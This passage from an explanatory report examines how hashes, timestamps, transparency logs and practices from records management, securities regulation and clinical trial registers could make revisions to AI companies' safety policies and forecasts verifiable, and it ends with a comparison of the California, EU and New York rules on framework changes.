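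But the company can rewrite all three. The official Git book explains how to change old commits, reorder them, delete them, or remove a file from every version at once. These tools are for tidying up work before sharing it, and the book advises developers to treat anything they have shared as final. Users can also set the dates themselves, in any of the formats listed in Git's *Date Formats*. *Lessons of History*, a chapter of a Git tutorial, creates an entire history from a text file, with one commit by "Alice" in 1970 and another by "Bob" in 2000, although Git dates only from 2005.

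A rewritten history passes Git's own checks because all its hashes are correct. It conflicts only with copies that other people made earlier. Such copies are easy to make, since cloning a repository normally copies its whole history. A policy's Git history is therefore good evidence if several independent people cloned it before a dispute, but weak evidence if the company has the only copy.

Git also still uses an old hash function, SHA-1, by default. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A company that prepared such a pair in advance could publish the "will" version and later swap in the "may" version without changing the hash. The attack does not let anyone create a second file with the same hash as one that somebody else wrote honestly. Git also has protections against the known methods. Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* lists a stronger function,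 SHA-256, as the default for new repositories from version 3.0.

### Hashes and secret forecasts

SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. In *Easy Cryptographic Timestamping of Files*, Gwern hashes the sentence "I have a secret." and gets a value that starts with 7306a744 and ends with ae92b8f1. Anyone who hashes the same characters gets the same value, and changing one character gives a completely different one. There are about $10^{77}$ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

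Deleting even a space produces a completely different hash, so a hash can show that a text has changed but not how much. Gwern's command also added an invisible line break after the sentence, which affected the hash. Authors should therefore keep the exact file they hashed, rather than a retyped copy.

A forecaster can use a hash to commit to a forecast without revealing it. Suppose an employee of an AI company believes there is a 70% chance that the company will publish its model's weights by 31 December, but can't say so in public yet. The employee publishes the hash of the forecast in January and the forecast itself a year later. Readers then hash the forecast and check that the result matches the hash published in January.

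The problem is that readers can guess a short forecast. If they suspect the wording and need only the percentage, they can hash all 101 versions from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. Even if they have to try 1,000 wordings and 365 deadlines, that makes only

$$101 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \approx 37 \text{ million}$$

texts, which takes 37 seconds at a million hashes a second.

The solution is to add a long random secret to the text before hashing it. A 128-bit secret has $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take about $10^{19}$ years, and the reader would have to start again for each possible wording. The forecaster publishes the secret with the text at the end of the year. A forecaster who loses the secret can no longer prove that the text matches the hash.

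The secret also needs its own line in the file. If it ran directly into the words "70% chance", the forecaster could later claim that the 7 was the last character of the secret and that the forecast was "0% chance", because the hash would be the same either way.

### Haber and Stornetta's linked records

A hash commitment is useful only if readers know when the forecaster made it. Gwern points out that this creates a second timestamping problem. Someone else has to record the date, because a forecaster who posts the hash on a personal blog can replace it as easily as the forecast.

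*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with a "digital safety-deposit box", a service that keeps a dated copy of every document it receives. Such a service could read its customers' documents, lose them, or help a customer lie about a date. Sending only a document's hash keeps its contents private. If the service adds the time to the hash, signs the result and returns it, it doesn't have to store anything, but it can still sign a false date.

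To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked each certificate to the one before it. The certificate for request number $n$ is

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \text{ID}_n,\ y_n,\ L_n)$$

where $t_n$ is the time, $\text{ID}_n$ identifies the customer and $y_n$ is the hash of the document. The link $L_n$ contains the previous request's time, customer and hash, along with a hash of the previous link:

$$L_n = (t_{n-1},\ \text{ID}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1}))$$

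Suppose a forecaster bribes the service in December to date a new forecast to March. The next certificate would have to contain the new forecast's hash, but another customer has held that certificate since March, and it contains a different hash. The service can't issue a certificate for a future date either, because it would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of customers so long that a sceptic gives up checking it.

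The scheme relies on customers keeping their certificates. Surety, a company that has used these ideas since 1995, instead prints a hash in the New York Times. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) describes how the service combines all the requests from a period with the previous period's hash to make one new hash, which it publishes. To change an old date, a forger would have to replace newspapers in libraries and homes. Customers still have to trust the service to accept their requests, and the newspaper to print the same hash in every copy.

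### RFC 3161 and OpenTimestamps

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), generally known as RFC 3161, sets out a simpler system. The user sends a timestamping authority only a hash of the document, so the authority never sees the document itself. The authority then returns the hash and the time with its signature.

This is quick and convenient, but it does not link the certificates, so trust in every stamp depends on the authority's signing key. Anyone who steals the key can backdate stamps, and then nobody can trust the genuine stamps signed with it. Adams and colleagues suggest getting stamps from two authorities. They also recommend stamping old stamps again, because every key has a limited life. Haber and Stornetta had proposed the same remedy for ageing hash functions. If someone stamps an old certificate with a new method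 before the old method fails, the original date remains credible.

The stamp does not name the person who asked for it. This is a problem for secret forecasts, because a rival could copy a published hash and get a stamp for it too. When the forecaster revealed the text, both would have a valid stamp. Forecasters can solve this problem by including their names in the text before they hash it.

OpenTimestamps, which Peter Todd released as a public test version in 2016, replaces the authority with the Bitcoin blockchain. A server collects hashes from many users, hashes them in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash is left, forming a *Merkle tree*. The server puts the last hash in a Bitcoin transaction, and each user gets the steps that lead from their file to a dated block of transactions. To check a stamp, a reader repeats the steps.

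The service is free because one transaction can cover any number of files. Creating a stamp takes about a second and confirming it takes a few hours. Peter Todd considers the date very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly accurate to within a day, which is enough for most forecasts. Dozens of companies use the service, according to slides from SFSCON (2025), a conference on free software.

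A stamp is weakest before the user has the full proof, because it still relies on a "calendar" server to supply the missing steps. OpenTimestamps uses two calendars by default, and users can download the complete proof once Bitcoin has confirmed the stamp. It is safest to do this promptly, because a service can close. OriginStamp, which Gwern originally used for daily stamps, has since closed, and checking one of its stamps required its list of the other hashes from that day.

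### What a valid timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but not when the author wrote it, so Haber and Stornetta recommended treating a stamp only as evidence against backdating. For the same reason, stamping an archived page doesn't show that the page is genuine. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*, Peter Todd stamped 750 million of the archive's files. Readers can use those stamps to detect changes made to the files afterward, but not changes made before.

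Even so, an early stamp makes tampering much less plausible, because a forger would have needed to change the file before knowing that it would matter. Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that routinely stamps all its documents. By the time the company discovers which ones are incriminating, it is too late to change them.

A stamp also doesn't show that a text was public. Peter Todd warns that people can create valid timestamps for things nobody else ever saw. In March, the company with the invented policy could publish the version with "will" and privately stamp a second version with "may". In July, it could produce the second version with a genuine March timestamp, even though readers had seen only the first.

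A timestamp also doesn't show that the author believed the text. A forecaster can timestamp both "the company will publish its weights" and "the company will not publish its weights" on the same day, then reveal only the one that turns out to be right.

### Revealing only the right forecast

This trick works for any number of questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. A forecaster can write out all of them, add a different secret to each, and timestamp the hash of every one. When the results are known, the forecaster reveals the one set that is entirely correct and hides the other 1,023. Readers who check the hash and the date will find that both are genuine.

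Timestamping about 1,000 sheets would take only about 17 minutes at one stamp a second. Combining them in a Merkle tree first would reduce the job to one stamp.

A forecaster who doesn't need a perfect record can manage with far fewer sheets. With two sheets, one marked yes for every question and the other marked no, at least one will have five or more of the ten answers right. For seven of the questions, a standard error-correcting code gives 16 sets of answers, one of which always has at least six right. Combining each of these with all eight possible sets of answers to the other three questions gives 128 sheets, at least one of which will have nine or more answers right.

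| Secret sheets | Chance that one is perfect, if all results are equally likely | Correct answers guaranteed on the best sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 5 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 8 |
| 128 | 12.5% | 9 |
| 1,024 | 100% | 10 |

A perfect sheet that would be impressive as the forecaster's only one is worthless if it was one of 1,024. Readers need to know how many commitments the forecaster made, and better encryption or more accurate timestamps can't reveal that number.

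A public register could supply that number. Each forecaster would add commitments under their own name, the register would number them, and nobody could delete one. Haber and Stornetta suggested that companies do something similar by adding the hash of each day's documents to a log and then timestamping the log. An outsider could then tell from the log whether a document had gone missing.

The register would need a few rules to be hard to cheat:

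- Each hash must come directly from one secret and one complete text. Otherwise, a single entry could be the top of a Merkle tree with 1,024 sheets under it.
- Each entry must have a date by which the author will reveal the text. If the author misses it, the forecast gets the worst possible score.
- The register must check who its users are, since a forecaster with 1,024 accounts could abandon all but the successful one.

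Under these rules, a forecaster no longer benefits from making every possible forecast. If the forecaster reveals all 1,024 sheets, half of the answers are wrong and the average Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as answering 50% to every question. Keeping the bad sheets secret makes the average even worse.

Some people have good reasons never to reveal a text, for example if it describes an unfixed security flaw. They can still use a hash to show later that they had thought about something in advance. But a hash without a promise to reveal the text shouldn't count towards a forecasting record.

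### How a transparency log works

A register's reliability depends on its operator, who could quietly remove an entry as a favor to a friend. A *transparency log* is a public list that the operator can extend but can't otherwise change without leaving evidence.

Suppose a log has four entries: the March policy, a forecast, the May policy and a model card. The log hashes each entry to get $h_1$ to $h_4$, and then builds a Merkle tree, where $\|$ means that two hashes are joined end to end:

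$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2) \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4) \qquad R_4 = H(h_{12} \| h_{34})$$

The operator signs and publishes $R_4$, the *root*. Because the root depends on every entry, changing one word in the March policy would change $h_1$, then $h_{12}$, and finally the root.

A journalist with a copy of the March policy can check that it is in the log without downloading the other entries. The operator sends an *inclusion proof*, which here consists of the hashes $h_2$ and $h_{34}$. The journalist hashes the policy to get $h_1$, combines it with $h_2$ to get $h_{12}$, and combines that with $h_{34}$. If the result equals the published root, the policy is in the log.

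The proof needs two hashes for a log of four entries, and one more each time the log doubles. A log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design that needed only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log, but not how many others the same author has made. Someone who wants to count a forecaster's commitments therefore has to read the full log, which is practical because the hashes of a million documents take up only 32 megabytes.

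The log also has to show that it hasn't changed its old entries as it grew. Suppose it adds two more entries, with the combined hash $h_{56}$. The new root is

$$R_6 = H(R_4 \| h_{56})$$

In a *consistency proof*, a reader who saved $R_4$ asks for $h_{56}$ and checks that the two produce $R_6$. If the operator had replaced "will" with "may" in the March policy, the old part of the tree would no longer produce $R_4$, and the check would fail.

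### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for journalists that contains the policy with "will" and one for regulators that contains it with "may". Each log would be internally consistent, so both groups would receive valid proofs. They would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

Independent *witnesses* can make this comparison routine. A witness stores the last root it saw and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness that has signed a root from one version of the log therefore can't sign a root from the other.

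Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness must have signed both. If readers require four signatures, the two roots need eight, so at least three witnesses must have cheated or failed to check. The higher requirement is safer, but the log becomes unusable if two witnesses go offline.

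Universities, newspapers and rival AI companies could all act as witnesses with a small program, since they wouldn't need to read the documents or judge whether a policy has become weaker. Rival companies might be particularly good witnesses because they have little reason to help each other rewrite a record.

### Certificate Transparency

The web already has a system like this, called Certificate Transparency. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site belongs to the bank. Hundreds of organisations can issue certificates, and one that makes a mistake or gets hacked could give a criminal a certificate for the bank's address. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs, so the bank can look for any it didn't request. *Right to History* reports that the system protects billions of certificates.

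A log gives the issuer a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to include the certificate. In a draft revision of the standard, Laurie explains that anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log can't provide one, that is evidence of misbehavior. The check can happen afterwards, so it doesn't slow down visits to the website.

Certificate Transparency shows that public logs can work at a very large scale. Major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so an issuer that ignores the logs will soon get complaints from customers. A log of AI policies would lack this enforcement, because people can open a safety policy whether or not anyone has logged it. Regulators, journalists or large customers would have to insist on logging, for example by refusing to give a company credit for a commitment that isn't in the log.

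A public log also lets people detect problems but doesn't prevent them, so someone has to check it. A bank has a strong motive to look for false certificates in its own name, but nobody has quite the same motive to read every revision of every AI company's policy.

### Proposals for AI

Researchers have proposed similar records for AI models and their behaviour. *Atlas* (2025) describes a log of the files and steps used to make a model, with a Merkle tree for each stage and links between the trees. *AIBoMGen* (2026) generates a verifiable list of a model's components for each training job. The paper criticises ordinary model cards because developers write them by hand and others cannot verify their claims.

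*Right to History* would log the actions of AI agents. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) tests whether records of an AI system's individual policy decisions survive a crash after the system has confirmed them. It acknowledges that its design has no public service or witnesses, so the design is a local source of evidence, not a full transparency log.

These designs focus on models, training and individual actions, but extending them to documents would be technically easy, because a PDF of a safety framework can be hashed like any other file. A company could also put the hash of a model's weights in its system card, which would tie the card to one exact model. People who download an open model could check the hash themselves, but customers who use a model through a company's servers would still have to trust the company.

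The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) warns that a hash can identify a model but doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. Similarly, a log could prove that a company promised outside testing on 5 March, but not that the tests took place.

### Recording one forecast

A forecaster can use most of these methods now, before anyone builds a register. If a forecast doesn't need to be secret, publishing the text immediately is better than publishing a hash, because readers can see it and don't have to trust the forecaster to reveal it later.

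1. Write a plain text file with the question, the probability, the deadline, the rule for deciding the outcome, the author's name and a serial number, such as "forecast 7".
2. If the forecast has to stay secret, add a random 128-bit secret on its own line and the date on which the text will become public.
3. Stamp the file with OpenTimestamps. For an important forecast, also get a stamp from an RFC 3161 authority.
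4. Publish the text, or its hash if it is secret, in a numbered public list, and save the list in a web archive.
5. Download the complete timestamp the next day. Keep it with the original file and any secret in at least two places.
6. To change the forecast, write a new file that includes the hash of the old one, and leave the old one online.

The software is free, and stamping each forecast should take a few minutes once it is set up. Checking a stamp takes more effort, because a reader who doesn't want to rely on someone else's server needs to run Bitcoin software.

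The serial numbers are a limited substitute for a proper register. Readers can use them to notice that forecast 7 has disappeared from the list, provided that an archive or another reader saved it, but not to detect a second list under another name.

### Recording one policy page

An outsider who saves a company's policy has to show that the file really came from the company. A critic could write a fake policy containing the word "will" and get a valid timestamp for it. Copies in independent archives help, because the critic would also have had to get the fake into those archives as the company's policy.

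An outsider should hash a downloaded file, not a replayed archive page. For ordinary web pages, the outsider should also check which files the hash covers, because Gwern's script timestamps only the main file and could miss policy text that the page loads separately.

The company can remove doubt about where each version came from by signing it with a digital key. It should then timestamp the signature. Peter Todd points out that the date in an ordinary signature is weak evidence by itself, because anyone who steals the key can sign a new document with an old date.

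| Step | Who does it | Approximate cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the policy file | Anyone | One minute | The exact wording |
| Save the page in two independent archives | Anyone | A few minutes | Evidence that the company published it |
| Timestamp the downloaded file | Anyone | Seconds, plus a few hours for confirmation | Evidence that the wording existed by that day |
| Sign each version and timestamp the signature | The company | Initial setup, then minutes for each version | Evidence that the company issued it |
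| Add each version to an outside log | The company and the log's operator | Staff and servers for the log, plus several witnesses | The same list of versions for every reader |

The last row takes the most work, because somebody has to run the log for many years and recruit witnesses who will stay that long. But one log could serve all the AI companies, and it would receive few entries. Even Anthropic, which revised its main policy four times between February and July 2026, would have added only five versions.

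Someone would still have to read each new version, ideally with the changes marked, to see which ones matter, as with the edit histories on AI Impacts' wiki and Hugging Face.

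## What record-keeping in other fields shows

Archivists, stockbrokers and medical researchers needed trustworthy records long before AI companies began publishing safety policies. The rules in these fields deal with most of the problems that silent revision causes. Medical researchers have also tested how well a public version history works in practice.

### Four tests for a record

ISO 15489, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) lists as current, sets out the general principles of records management. QMUL's *ISO 15489* defines a record as information that an organisation or person keeps "as evidence and information" to meet legal obligations or do business. An AI company's safety policy fits this definition because the company writes it in the course of business and other people treat it as evidence of a promise.

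A good record under the standard is *authentic*, meaning that it is what it claims to be. It is also *reliable*, or full and accurate. It has *integrity* if it is complete and unaltered, and it is *usable* if people can find, open and understand it. Several of the documents in earlier sections fail one of these tests:

| Test | What a reader of a policy page needs to know | A document that fails |
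|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Did the company issue this text on this date? | A Google model card whose "Updated" date may or may not be the date of an edit |
| Reliable | Is this a full and accurate account? | OpenAI's 2025 changelog, which omits the weaker promise on outside access |
| Complete and unaltered | Is this the text that people read at the time? | Meta's second file labelled version 1.1 |
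| Usable | Can I still open it? | The first three versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework |

However, the standard does not require an organisation to show its records to the public. BSI's *BS ISO 15489-1:2016* (2016) describes the aim as evidence that is accessible "to those who need it, for as long as it is required", and each organisation decides who needs it and for how long. A company could keep every old policy in an archive open only to its own lawyers and still follow ISO 15489, but outsiders would have nothing to check.

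The standard also covers assigned responsibilities, monitoring, and the "disposition" of records, which includes destroying them. Suppose the company with the invented policy on outside testing wanted to manage its page this way. It could adopt four rules:

- The head of policy approves every edit to the page and answers questions about it.
- Every change to the public file, even a corrected typo, gets a new version number and date.
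- Each version stays online for ten years after the company replaces it, or for longer if a model released under it is still in use.
- The company removes an old version only with written approval, and leaves a note in its place with the version number, its dates, its hash and the reason for removal.

The rule on version numbers would have prevented all nine re-uploads under the same label that Zhu found. The ten years start when the company replaces a version, since otherwise a policy could be due for deletion while still in force. The rule on removal would have helped readers when Anthropic took down its White House commitments.

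ISO itself follows part of this advice. It publishes a redline of the 2016 edition that marks changed headings even in the table of contents.

### Storage that nobody can rewrite, or a log of every change

US stockbrokers have to follow much stricter rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, requires them under Rule 17a-4 to preserve records such as daily lists of trades. From 1997, brokers could keep these records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could overwrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). In the *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the SEC's chair compared this to burning a music CD, where you had to get the playlist right the first time.

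In October 2022, the SEC gave broker-dealers a second option for keeping electronic records, an audit trail. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that the trail must include every modification and deletion, the time of each, and the identity of any person responsible. It must also include any other information needed to recreate the original record.

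The SEC gave its reasons in *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). Brokers ran their businesses on systems that they updated constantly, and many kept a separate WORM (write once, read many) system only to satisfy the rule. The WORM copies were static snapshots and hard to search, so even SEC staff normally asked for records from the everyday systems and requested the WORM copies when they suspected that someone had altered a record.

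Trade associations had wanted a looser rule that required brokers to have only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard lacked a "specific and testable outcome". With either WORM or an audit trail, an inspector can ask for the original record and see whether the broker produces it. The same test would work well for AI policies. A company's assurance that it has good version control is hard to check, but anyone could ask Meta for the exact text of its framework on 27 March 2025, the day before the date Zhu gives for the replacement file.

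An audit trail probably suits policy pages better than WORM storage. WORM protects only the copies someone puts into it, and an editor who considers a change minor may not save a new copy. A publishing system that logs every change automatically will record that edit too. But companies revise their main policies only a few times a year, so they could easily keep a WORM copy of each version as well, with little of the expense that brokers complained about. Those copies would be useful if anyone suspected tampering with the log.

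Companies might object that a full log would expose their internal drafts. The SEC dealt with a similar worry by applying the audit trail only to final records. A broker's list of trades may change all day, but the trail only has to cover the finished daily list. A log for a policy page could likewise start at publication.

Rule 17a-4 also requires an executive at the firm or an outside company to promise in writing to provide the records to regulators. The public has no right to the records, so a broker's audit trail helps only if a regulator asks for it.

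### Why medical trials have public registers

Clinical trial registers are the best test of whether a public version history works, because anyone can read them. Before a trial begins, the researchers enter its *primary outcome*, the main thing they plan to measure, and usually several secondary outcomes. A heart-drug trial might have deaths within a year as its primary outcome and blood pressure as a secondary one. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, lets researchers update their entries but keeps the old versions and can show two versions side by side.

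The purpose is to stop researchers from choosing their outcomes after seeing the results. Suppose a trial measures 14 independent outcomes of a drug that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

Researchers who report only that outcome will make a useless drug look effective about half the time. Researchers can still change an outcome for a good reason, but CONSORT, a widely used set of guidelines for reporting trials, asks them to declare and explain the change in the published paper.

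### What COMPare found

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked in *COMPare* whether five leading medical journals followed this rule. They took all 67 trials that the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 and looked for each trial's protocol from before it started. If none was public, they used the register, going back through its old versions if necessary. They then searched the paper for every planned outcome and any new ones. At least three people checked each trial, which took one to seven hours. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, so their figures cover only undeclared changes.

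Thirteen of the 67 papers left out at least one primary outcome. Of 818 planned secondary outcomes, 367 did not appear anywhere. The researchers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, about five per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
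| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with undeclared changes. The journals published 23 of the letters, and The Lancet took an average of 150 days to publish one. The BMJ formally corrected the outcomes of one trial, Annals corrected a statement about data sharing in another, and the other 56 received no formal correction.

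Many of the editors did not accept that there was a problem. CONSORT listed the New England Journal of Medicine as an endorsing journal, but its editors replied that they had never required authors to comply. They also argued that interested readers could compare the paper with the register. JAMA's editors thought errors in a register were more a matter for the people who ran it. Annals printed a critique of the project and cautioned readers against relying on the project's assessments. After that, no author of an Annals trial replied about their outcomes.

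The editors had some reasonable points. Register entries can be vague or out of date, and Goldacre and colleagues themselves found one trial whose protocol and two register entries, all from the same period, listed three different sets of planned outcomes. The Annals editors also objected that trials can't be perfectly designed at the start, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them.

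Goldacre and colleagues also judged their own accuracy. They acknowledged two errors among 756 discrepancies and rejected all nine errors that the New England Journal of Medicine alleged. But they published every coding sheet, so readers can check who was right. The results for Annals and the BMJ rest on very few trials, and the results for all the journals may not apply to less prestigious ones.

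The registers preserved the evidence, and Goldacre and colleagues compared it with the papers. The process failed because the editors did not have to answer. The team had hoped to continue the checks but gave up because of the workload and because journals rejected most of the letters.

### Changes that only the history shows

A reader who checks a paper only against the current register entry can miss an earlier change to that entry. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) covers the full register histories of 1,746 trials at German university medical centres. In 23% of the trials, the registered primary outcome changed after the trial had started.

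They then compared a random sample of 292 trials with the published papers. Across all stages, a primary outcome changed in 161 of the trials, and only two of the papers mentioned it. In 41 trials (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, so only older versions of the entry showed a change. Most of these changes were minor, such as a different time of measurement, but in 13 trials the researchers had added, dropped, promoted or demoted a primary outcome. A reviewer who judges an AI company only by its current policy will miss earlier changes in the same way.

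It is unclear whether researchers have become more open since then. Holst and colleagues found fewer discrepancies in more recently registered trials, but this may be partly because those trials had less time to change. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review of 70 articles, estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and this figure did not vary detectably with the year of the article. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* still found discrepancies in more than a quarter of stomach and liver trials from 2017 to 2021.

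In October 2026, *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues) reported that researchers had changed the registered outcomes in 51 of 54 trials, all of which came after a 2017 US rule that strengthened registration. In about 90% of the 51, neither the register entry nor the trial's paper acknowledged the change. These figures look much worse than the earlier ones, but they use a broader definition of a change. It includes making an outcome more specific, which often helps readers. The share with a major change to a primary outcome was 48%. In almost all the trials with changes, the changes were recorded after the researchers had finished collecting the main data, when a change deserves the most suspicion.

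### Giving someone the job of comparing

Peer reviewers, the outside experts who assess a paper before publication, could catch these changes early. But in the survey *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, only a third of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a trial had looked at its register entry. Many of the others found the entry hard or inconvenient to get.

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested whether giving reviewers at 13 medical journals a sheet with a trial's registration date and registered primary outcomes would make published outcomes match registered ones more often. Each journal began with its normal process and switched to the sheets at a randomly assigned time. Among published papers, 38% had a primary outcome that matched a clear, advance registration under the normal process, compared with 40% with the sheets. The study found no evidence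 that the sheets helped, though it could have missed a modest effect.

A more demanding approach assigns one reviewer to compare the paper with the register. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tried this on 21 manuscripts at two journals, and the manuscripts' authors dealt with most of the reviewers' comments. This was a small feasibility study without a comparison group, so it doesn't show that the method reduces undeclared changes. But the method fixes two weaknesses of the earlier attempts, because it makes someone responsible for comparing the versions and gives authors who want their paper accepted a strong reason to respond.

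Like the information sheet, an AI company's public page of old policies makes a comparison possible but does not require anyone to make one.

### Stealth corrections in journals

Journals also change papers after publication. According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification*, they usually attach a notice that explains what changed and why. A redline does not give the reason for a change.

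Some publishers change articles without posting a correction notice. In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2024) define a *stealth correction* as a change to a published article without a correction note or any other sign of the change. They found 131 affected articles from 2005 to 2024. They had noticed some themselves and found others through PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on papers, or through the social media accounts of people who look for research misconduct.

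*Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, February 2026) added 32 cases. Nineteen altered the record of the editorial process, eight altered the article's content, four changed additional information such as funding or ethics statements, and one changed an author's details.

These numbers can't be turned into a rate because nobody searched a random sample of articles. As Aquarius told Radboudumc, the changes are secret, so nobody knows how often they happen. Zhu's study of AI frameworks is stronger in this respect because it counted disclosed changes as well as silent ones.

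Sixteen of the new cases resemble a company weakening its policy to pass a review. In these cases, the publisher MDPI had moved articles out of special issues whose editors had co-written them. The Directory of Open Access Journals can remove a journal from its list if a special issue's editor is an author of more than 25% of the issue's articles. If an editor co-wrote 6 of the 20 articles in an issue (30%), moving two of them elsewhere leaves 4 out of 18 (22%), and the issue appears to have followed the rule. MDPI denied that removing an article from a special issue's web page was a stealth correction.

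Aquarius and colleagues found three Elsevier articles in which someone had replaced an image without a formal notice, although the publisher had said that it did not correct articles without one. Elsevier retracted all three 4 to 12 months after readers had noticed the changes.

Aquarius and colleagues want publishers to log every change publicly, preferably with software that does so automatically. The log would be like a broker's audit trail that anyone could read. They also recommend clear definitions of each type of correction, because publishers still don't agree on when a correction needs a notice. They want scientists to keep reporting the cases they find.

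There is a little evidence that reporting silent changes helps to stop them. Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases of MDPI moving articles in this way. They suggest that a new correction process, which also covers minor corrections, may have ended the practice. MDPI introduced that process after the first study drew attention to the problem, but it may have had other reasons for doing so.

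### What AI policies lack

Researchers don't control the register that lists their clinical trial, but an AI company usually keeps its policy history on its own website. An independent register or public log would put that history outside the company's control.

Trials also have a natural time for comparing the plan with the result, because they end. A safety policy has no end date, but a model's release could serve the same purpose. The company could use the system card to list every change to its policy since it began testing the model, with a reason for each, much as trial reports should under CONSORT. If the company in the invented example started testing in April, changed "will" to "may" in May and released the model in June, it would have to list the change. The list would omit any weakening of the policy just before testing began, so it might need to start from the previous model's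 release.

In medical research, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* recommends choosing a single authoritative public record and having every other document refer to it. AI companies could do the same, so that readers don't get one account from a changelog and another from a website's summary, as they did with version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy.

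AI policies are much easier to monitor than clinical trials in one respect, since there are far fewer of them. Checking 67 trials from only six weeks of five journals, at one to seven hours each, takes between 67 and 469 hours. Only about a dozen AI companies have frameworks to follow, so a small group could compare every new version with the last one.

Making the companies respond would be harder. A journal's editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors explain a change, and an SEC inspector can demand a broker's records. Unless the law gives a regulator similar powers, nobody can block an AI company's new policy until the company explains what changed. Google replied when The Midas Project asked about Gemini 3 Deep Think, but it could have ignored the question, as the New England Journal of Medicine ignored COMPare's appeal.

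## What the law requires when a safety framework changes

California and the European Union already have rules under which AI companies explain changes to their safety frameworks, and New York will have them from 1 January 2027. None of these rules requires a company to list every change or to keep its old framework online. A company can therefore follow all of them and still leave readers unable to tell which promise it withdrew.

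### The rules in California, the EU and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

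The EU's rules are less direct. Its main AI law, the AI Act, imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's part on frameworks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to include a changelog with every update, explaining how and why the framework changed. They also promise to give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of approving it. A company can refuse to sign and show that it complies with the Act another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

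New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act much closer to California's law. It adopted the same revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The duties in the table come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is not yet in force, as the official code marks it as effective from 1 January 2027.

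| | California (SB 53) | EU code of practice | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Large frontier developers | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Large frontier developers with models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Trigger | A "material modification" | Any update | A "material modification" |
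| What the public gets | The new framework and a justification | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The new framework and a justification |
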